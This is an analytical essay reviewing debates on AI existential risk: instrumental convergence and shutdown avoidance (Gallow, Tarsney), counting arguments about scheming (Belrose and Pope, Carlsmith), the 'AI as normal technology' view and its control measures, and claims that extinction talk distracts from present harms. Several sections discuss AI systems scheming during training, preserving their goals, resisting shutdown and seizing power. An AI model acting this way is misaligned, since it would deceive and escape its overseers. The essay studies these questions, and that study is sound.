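In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia whose desires are a random draw, an assumption that Thorstad disputes but Gallow grants for the sake of argument. He then asks what Sia would probably do. His key step is to distinguish what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. Predicting Sia's behaviour likewise requires knowing what she would have to give up, the risks and her alternatives, as well as the benefits.

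He proves that, in a single decision between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is consistent with the shutdown example, in which random desires favour continuing three times out of four. Continuing is the start of three different plans, and its advantage comes from being able to choose among them later.

Gallow does find some biases when Sia makes decisions in sequence. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later. In many cases, she also leans towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. If the values of all three possible outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times out of three, because it lets her choose between two of those outcomes. Southan, Ward and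 Semler dispute this last bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Sia, his hypothetical AI, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills her one time in six and otherwise gives her the same choice again. Pulling the trigger leads to more possible choices, so if Sia commits to a whole plan in advance, she will probably pull it. Gallow adds that killing everyone would not clearly give her more choices, since other people constantly force decisions on us. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains grains of truth but is "mostly false", and gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

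Commenters on a draft pressed Gallow about plans that begin by gaining power. He answered that Sia, his hypothetical AI, is subject to two opposing biases. There are more such plans, which makes her more likely to choose one, but they are also less predictable, which makes her less likely to. He said he had no idea which bias is stronger, so his results leave the most important case undecided.

### Tarsney's reply

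The best formal defence of instrumental convergence is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). It compares the sets of prospects that an agent could bring about, where a prospect assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, get whatever would follow its death, and could also get other things, then no ranking of outcomes makes death the better choice. The argument doesn't count states, so splitting shutdown into ten states wouldn't affect it. Tarsney concludes that survival is a convergent goal, at least for an idealised agent that always maximises expected utility and has no preferences about particular acts themselves, such as an aversion to seeking power.

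He also proves that this predicts little. Most real choices make some options available and remove others, so they can't be ranked by power in general. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two outcomes and wants to avoid the third is certain to get one it likes with the first option, but has only a 4/5 chance with the second. An agent that cares about just one outcome gets it half the time with the first option and 3/5 of the time with the second. Which option gives the agent more useful power therefore depends on what it wants.

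The usefulness of power gives some reason to expect an AI to seek it, but only if the AI could get far enough ahead of everyone else to gain near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost anything could satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney thinks such power would tempt most agents unless they had to give up a great deal to seek it or already expected to do well without it. In a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power, instrumental convergence may predict very little.

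The usual reason to expect such a lead is self-improvement. An AI system that improved itself would become better at making further improvements, and might quickly become far more capable than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that this story rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. These assumptions matter because if each round of improvement brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first, whereas if each round brings a bigger gain than the last, growth keeps accelerating. Even if Thorstad is right, AI could still become very powerful slowly, so his argument mainly makes a sudden, unrivalled lead less likely.

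### Belrose and Pope on scheming

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against a more specific fear, that an AI system will scheme, or behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* had argued that a very wide range of goals would lead a capable system to scheme, while a system that did not scheme would need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. On this argument, training should be more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

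Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so an astronomical number of rules fit all 992 examples, and nearly all fail on the rest. Yet such networks do generalise to new problems. Researchers have also shown that the bad solutions exist, by deliberately producing networks that are almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks often lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

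Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, and Dreamland has the same problem. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody can't justify a figure that low, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. They also briefly offer some reasons to think scheming is unlikely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it has an opportunity.

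Hubinger and others replied that the critics had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will learn a simple rule such as addition. Whether it also predicts scheming depends on how simple schemers are, which nobody has established.

Carlsmith conceded that his argument was not rigorous but thought it survived the parody. He imagined a man who eats out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about the man's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he chose a Chinese restaurant. If they learn that he recently chose to play golf, though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, they know that counting options can mislead them about him, but they still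 know little about his taste in food. Likewise, Carlsmith argued, successful generalisation shows that training favours some solutions, but not that it disfavours schemers. A schemer also generalises, because it pursues the same hidden goal during training and afterwards.

He also pointed out that some arguments for expecting scheming don't rely on counting. A system might acquire an unintended goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later work out that behaving as its trainers want would protect that goal. Belrose and Pope's parody doesn't address this scenario, though it remains only a possibility until someone shows how often it happens.

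### What a high score can't distinguish

More recent replies argue from the fact that training rewards outputs that score well. A system might score well because it wants to help, because it wants the score, or because it wants something else and understands what the graders reward. In a discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay that continued after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Steven Byrnes argued that a system with almost any goal could succeed in training, because a sufficiently capable planner would give the right answers whatever it wanted. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book states more broadly that "there are many ways to perform well in training".

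Another participant cited an experiment with a video game. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. The agent learned the intended rule, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes replied that such an agent is far too simple to scheme, so its good behaviour is not evidence about systems that could. He conceded that if scheming is unlikely for other reasons, counting goals adds almost nothing, and he wasn't sure that scheming was a good way to think about today's language models.

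Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that talk of a hidden "real" goal is confused. On their view, a goal is just a convenient description of how a system behaves. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Whether the frog was aiming at flies or at small black dots made no difference to natural selection, because it got fed either way. Carlsmith objects that people sometimes have explicit goals that explain what they do, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there.

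The frog example is less reassuring than Belrose and Pope intend. The difference between flies and black dots would matter as soon as someone flicked pellets at the frog. They say training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet, but developers can't safely train a system on real opportunities to take control. So their view doesn't remove the problem, even if it is right about what goals are.

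Critics also complain that proponents of the argument offer too little evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that they support their claim about alien preferences with an analogy to evolution and no testable theory. This is a fair complaint about the analogy. The point about scores is easier to test, since researchers can check whether models game their grading, though a model might behave well only because it knows it is being watched.

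### How much of the argument is left

The objections most weaken the idea that one can predict an AI system's goals by counting the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, rightly describes such an argument as applying only if there is no good reason to think otherwise. There is a great deal of other information about a trained system, so the theorems and the simple counts should carry almost no weight. The second premise then has to rest on evidence that training gives systems the wrong goals.

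Gallow refutes the general inference from "power is useful" to "AI will pursue it", and Tarsney restores it only where near-absolute power is within reach. Thorstad is right that catastrophic power-seeking needs a separate argument, but much of that argument would follow if a system had badly wrong goals and a good chance of taking control. If training leaves a capable planner with goals that give little weight to human welfare, and if it has a realistic chance of gaining near-total control without losing too much, it will probably have reason to take that chance. These critics don't refute this conditional claim, but they give good reasons to doubt that both conditions will hold by default.

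How much these criticisms matter depends on the standard of proof. Thorstad thinks the argument must be strong enough to justify the money and laws now devoted to existential risk, and by that standard it falls short. Tarsney notes that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Precautions require some reason to think the chance of catastrophe is not negligible, though not proof that catastrophe is the default. As Gallow says, finding such a reason will require studying the systems themselves.

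## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly. They think people can stay in control of it with methods that mostly exist already. They spend little time on what goals an AI system would have, and focus on how it could ever get enough power for those goals to matter.

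Many readers misunderstand the word "normal". Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that it doesn't mean "mundane" and that "we're not AI skeptics". He expects AI to transform mental work over "decades, not months or years".

### Why better models change the economy slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Language models are an invention. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of a product. Diffusion starts when people use the editor to make simple apps.

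A sudden advance in AI methods need not speed up their adoption. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little at first, and the benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. To benefit, owners had to redesign their factories around production lines, and then change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, people have further reason to go slowly. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Learning by trial and error is also slower when errors hurt people. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving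 cars needed more than two decades of a similar process.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust headline figures about AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests the kind of memorised knowledge that language models are good at, so a high score is weak evidence that they can practise law.

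### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI that people control would add to that power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but a capable system can't take control unless it first acquires a great deal of power. Alignment research aims to make a powerful system safe, whereas they would rather stop it from becoming powerful. If this is feasible, it undermines Tarsney's defence of instrumental convergence, which depends on AI having a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power.

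Narayanan and Kapoor propose to control AI systems mostly with ordinary engineering. Auditors would test a system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring software would alert a person when the system behaved unexpectedly. Security engineers already follow a rule of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, or add circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

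"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will mostly deploy AI safely out of self-interest, with the law filling the gaps. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper concedes that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product and regulators were slow to act. AI could easily follow the same path in some industries.

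Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to stories about badly specified goals. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them to save time, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with something important. This is convincing for a clumsy system, but much less so for one that behaves well because it recognises a test, since that system would pass every trial on the way to being trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it an engineering problem and expect developers to have the advantage, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help. They may be right, but this is a prediction about unfinished research. If it proved wrong, limits on access would still help, provided that companies kept to them, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe handing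 over whole tasks to AI as an "ever-present temptation".

### Resilience or restriction

"AI as Normal Technology" favours a policy of resilience, which means having many defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. It contrasts this with nonproliferation, or limiting who may have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

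"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing, in which criminals trick people with fraudulent emails, to argue that defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief. A developer could make it refuse both, but that would take the tool away from honest users. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people without that drawback, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

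Narayanan and Kapoor also think restricting the spread of capable models would backfire. The knowledge needed to build these models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh rules to keep the models scarce. If the rules did work, a few companies would control the technology and much of society would depend on the same few models. A single leak or flaw could then defeat the whole defence, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows.

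They also make a moral argument that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But by the same principle, people who never agreed to the risk can reasonably reject a company's product that might kill them.

They do not oppose safety research, however. They want more money for research on AI's risks, and they support audits, transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They credit technical safety researchers with "a great abundance of ideas" for preventing accidents. They also admit that some of their recommendations, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

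The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not of the risks. They replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and their case depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Their best precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has been better at this than people for years, and defenders have made good use of it even though anyone can download it for free.

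They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who didn't cause them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no such bottleneck. They consider American export controls on chips a modest measure, but doubt that the controls can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by more than a few months.

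A delay of a few months could be useful to defenders. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that defenders have six to seven months before anyone can download the cyber abilities of the best closed models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Restriction and resilience are therefore less opposed than they suggest, because restricting models can allow more time to build resilience.

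Recent cyberattacks support their advice but also show how hard it is to follow. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Many organisations evidently don't follow it, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Resilience also helps less against a disaster from which society could not recover.

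### The reply from the authors of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. The group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, would set the pace. Hospitals might take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study had found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another found that use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

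These figures show that AI spreads very quickly when nobody has to approve it. They don't show that doctors have handed over their decisions, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still in charge. The stronger point is that AI companies face little regulation, have expert staff and start using their newest models at once. If AI can speed up AI research, the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't depend on hospitals and factories adopting it quickly.

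They also questioned the comparison with self-driving cars. Like LeCun, they said these cars took companies decades because today's systems learn inefficiently, and they expected future systems to learn faster. They agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI research will become automated gradually, but argued that gradual change can still be dangerous, comparing it to skiing down the continuous face of Mount Everest.

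Other critics object to the label. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. Audrey Watters rejected the term in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk on AI in education. By contrast, Lee Vinsel wrote the same month in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026) that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

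In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, without finding any. The teams agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that developers should submit to independent audits. They also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

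Most revealingly, both teams agreed that AI is a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. They still disagree about whether a laboratory can build such a system. *AI 2027* argues that automated research will probably produce one. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take long experience in the real world. They acknowledge in the statement that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it builds better versions of itself.

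In a July talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. This condition makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful as reassurance, since safety researchers worry mostly about what happens after such a discontinuity.

### How fast AI has spread

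More than a billion people now use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A few years ago, staff at Anthropic were copying short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By 2025–2026, agents could write and edit entire files on their own. AI adoption has been far faster than the adoption of electricity in factories.

AI has had little effect on the American economy so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that wide use would not quickly produce large economic effects. But *AI 2027* also predicted that the economy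 would look fairly ordinary until shortly before strong AGI, so weak productivity figures are consistent with both views.

The joint forecasts have held up less well. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that it would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast about science failed more than two years early. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the limits they described apply to knowledge that requires experiments on people or organisations, which proofs do not require.

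By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their tone about AI agents doing long tasks. That month, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they and their colleagues accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

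### What would settle the dispute

Predictions that only one side made are better tests of the dispute. High benchmark scores won't settle it, because both teams expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years.

| Observation | When | Whom it would count against | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose personal assistant works out of the box | By the end of 2026 | Narayanan | Depends on how reliable it must be |
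| AI clearly beats teams of trained forecasters on world events | No date given | Narayanan and Kapoor | Roughly level |
| AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply | 2027 or 2028, by the companies' own claims | Narayanan and Kapoor | Has not happened |
| AI takes over AI research and progress does not accelerate | Once the research is automated | The *AI 2027* authors | Untested |
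| Strong AGI has still not arrived | After 2035 | The *AI 2027* authors | Open |

A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reported that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if he saw a reliable AI assistant in 2025–26. This account is second-hand and includes no threshold for reliability, which is what the two sides would argue about.

The forecasting prediction is more likely to be proved wrong. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers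 at raising real donations. That result is impressive, but it doesn't quite refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that donations are a poor test, since people often give willingly.

The normal-technology view will have passed its hardest test if AI agents learn to do open-ended AI research and progress still depends on slow experience in the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay in which they conclude from two case studies that agents can't yet do such research. It is less clear when to give up on the opposing view in *AI 2027*. Three of its authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, so each saw a 50 percent chance that it would come later.

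## Critics who say talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what governments should do about warnings of catastrophe, while other critics think the warnings themselves do damage. These critics include Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); the philosopher Émile Torres; the linguist Emily Bender; the sociologist Alex Hanna; and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They argue that talk of extinction makes AI look more powerful than it is and draws attention and money away from people AI already hurts. Gebru and Torres also argue that this talk comes from an ideology with roots in eugenics.

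### Present harms and who gains from the warnings

Researchers have documented many of the harms these critics have in mind. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites face-analysis software that makes more errors for some groups than others, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models that show prejudice against certain dialects. According to TIME, Gebru's institute also studies the poorly paid workers AI companies depend on, many of them in the Global South.

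Some safety advocates have openly ranked such harms below extinction. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hanna and Bender replied to this kind of reasoning in a 2023 *Scientific American* article whose title called it "end-of-humanity hype".

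AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* explains how the warnings might help the companies. Saying that AI could kill everyone implies that it is immensely powerful, which makes investors want a share of it and governments want to get it before China does. The warnings also narrow the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, which leaves out questions such as how much say nurses should have over AI in their hospitals.

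The claim that companies exaggerate AI's power has become less convincing. AI Now relied on a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those researchers may still be right, but AI's results in mathematics since then make it hard to call the technology weak. The claim that companies benefit from warnings of extinction holds up better, because it doesn't depend on whether the warnings are true. For the same reason, it doesn't show that they are false.

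### Gebru and Torres on "TESCREAL"

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres asked why companies want to build AGI. They traced the ambition to seven overlapping movements and combined the movements' initials into "TESCREAL".

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and become, or create, "posthuman" minds |
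| Singularitarianism | People will soon create a superhuman intelligence |
| Cosmism (its modern form) | Posthumans should spread through the universe and re-engineer it |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important in ethics |

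Torres, a former longtermist, explained the acronym at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The paper was becoming unmanageable because Torres and their co-author kept having to list every movement that someone like Bostrom belonged to. They connect the movements to eugenics through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, lists other features they think the movements share: a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that include a preoccupation with IQ, and the backing of billionaires.

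In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and uses the language of "safety" to avoid being held responsible. They apply the TESCREAL label both to people who promote AI, such as Andreessen, and to people who fear it, such as Yudkowsky, because they think the two camps imagine much the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there.

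Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders, because even Andreessen and Yudkowsky share assumptions that most people would find strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working on AGI holds these worldviews, but this admission makes it harder to explain the whole effort by the ideology.

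Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about facts, since someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. This seems right, and where an idea came from is not evidence of whether people will be able to control a machine. Its origins are more relevant to who should set the field's priorities, because the attitudes of donors and researchers can affect which harms they notice.

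The paper's best argument doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can test it properly, according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build well-defined systems for particular tasks. Safety researchers might draw a different conclusion, but they also complain that nobody can verify how a very general system will behave.

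### AlgorithmWatch and the field's closed circle

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, makes a more moderate case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to how people argue about them. They think treating AGI as inevitable leads people to ask how to align the system that is coming instead of which AI systems they want. They also object to false precision, because a survey of experts' guesses about an unprecedented event is not like a record of coin flips.

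They mainly object to a method of calculation that looks neutral. Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of saving a future with a trillion people in it. A simple expected-value calculation treats that action as worth ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, so almost no present harm could outweigh it. Violations of people's dignity or rights barely count in this calculation. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up this method.

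That is a strong objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and vast futures, but many people who fear AI don't rely on them. If Hubinger is right that the risk exceeds 10 percent within ten years, the expected death toll is at least 800 million people who are already alive. That argument depends on whether the 10 percent is credible, and the complaint about false precision is stronger there.

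The critics also think the field is too closed to notice its own bias. According to Silva and Oduro, a 2023 study by Ahmed and colleagues described an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary, shared methods and overlapping funders. As an example of its reach, Müller and Spielkamp cite a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access to his office, but not how anyone used it. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she could once avoid effective altruists, but that they were now at the forefront of AI funding and were in effect preventing her from doing her job.

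### Does extinction talk distract the public?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms could mean that the public worries less about those harms, that governments and companies do less about them, or that less money goes to people working on them. Only the claim about the public has been tested in a large experiment.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in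 the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the closest result to a distraction effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (adjusted *p* = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the third experiment. People also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

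*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. And a person can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but a minister with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget may have to choose between them.

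### Does it distract governments, funders and researchers?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on a December 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who looked for signs of distraction after that spring's warnings. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people worried about existential risk, called each piece of his evidence weak.

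On policy, Grunewald found that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit was better evidence for the critics' argument, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

Grunewald also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates depend on the assumption that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, which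 Grunewald admitted was unlikely to be true. On X, prominent AI ethics advocates seemed to gain followers faster after the warnings than before.

Foundations also continued to fund work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so 2023 was too early to detect a slow change in their priorities.

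More recently, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, and overtook ethics papers. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5 and 7 percent. The growth of safety research evidently did not shrink ethics research, although ethics research might have grown faster without it.

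Most of those safety papers were not about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 mainly concerned control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, though researchers publish much of that work outside conferences. Nearly three quarters dealt with how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave.

The critics' best evidence comes from AI companies' safety frameworks, which list the dangers that will trigger extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro point out that these frameworks converge on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. This is a real gap in what companies have promised, but they might have left it even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

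The evidence counts against the broad claim that talk of extinction has made people and governments neglect present harms. The narrower claim that it has influenced what companies count as a safety problem is plausible but largely untested.

### Three popular arguments, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues used interviews and opinion pieces to reconstruct three common arguments against worrying about existential risk. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute.

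As Swoboda and colleagues formulate it, the distraction argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They reply that these things may accompany extinction talk without resulting from it. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Politicians have not obviously neglected present harms either. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are likely, but think nobody has shown that they are large.

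According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious. Proponents conclude that there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence, because there are already good reasons to guard against such failings. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt that frailty explains every case, since researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call that a collective failing, but if every accident counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty gives no practical guidance.

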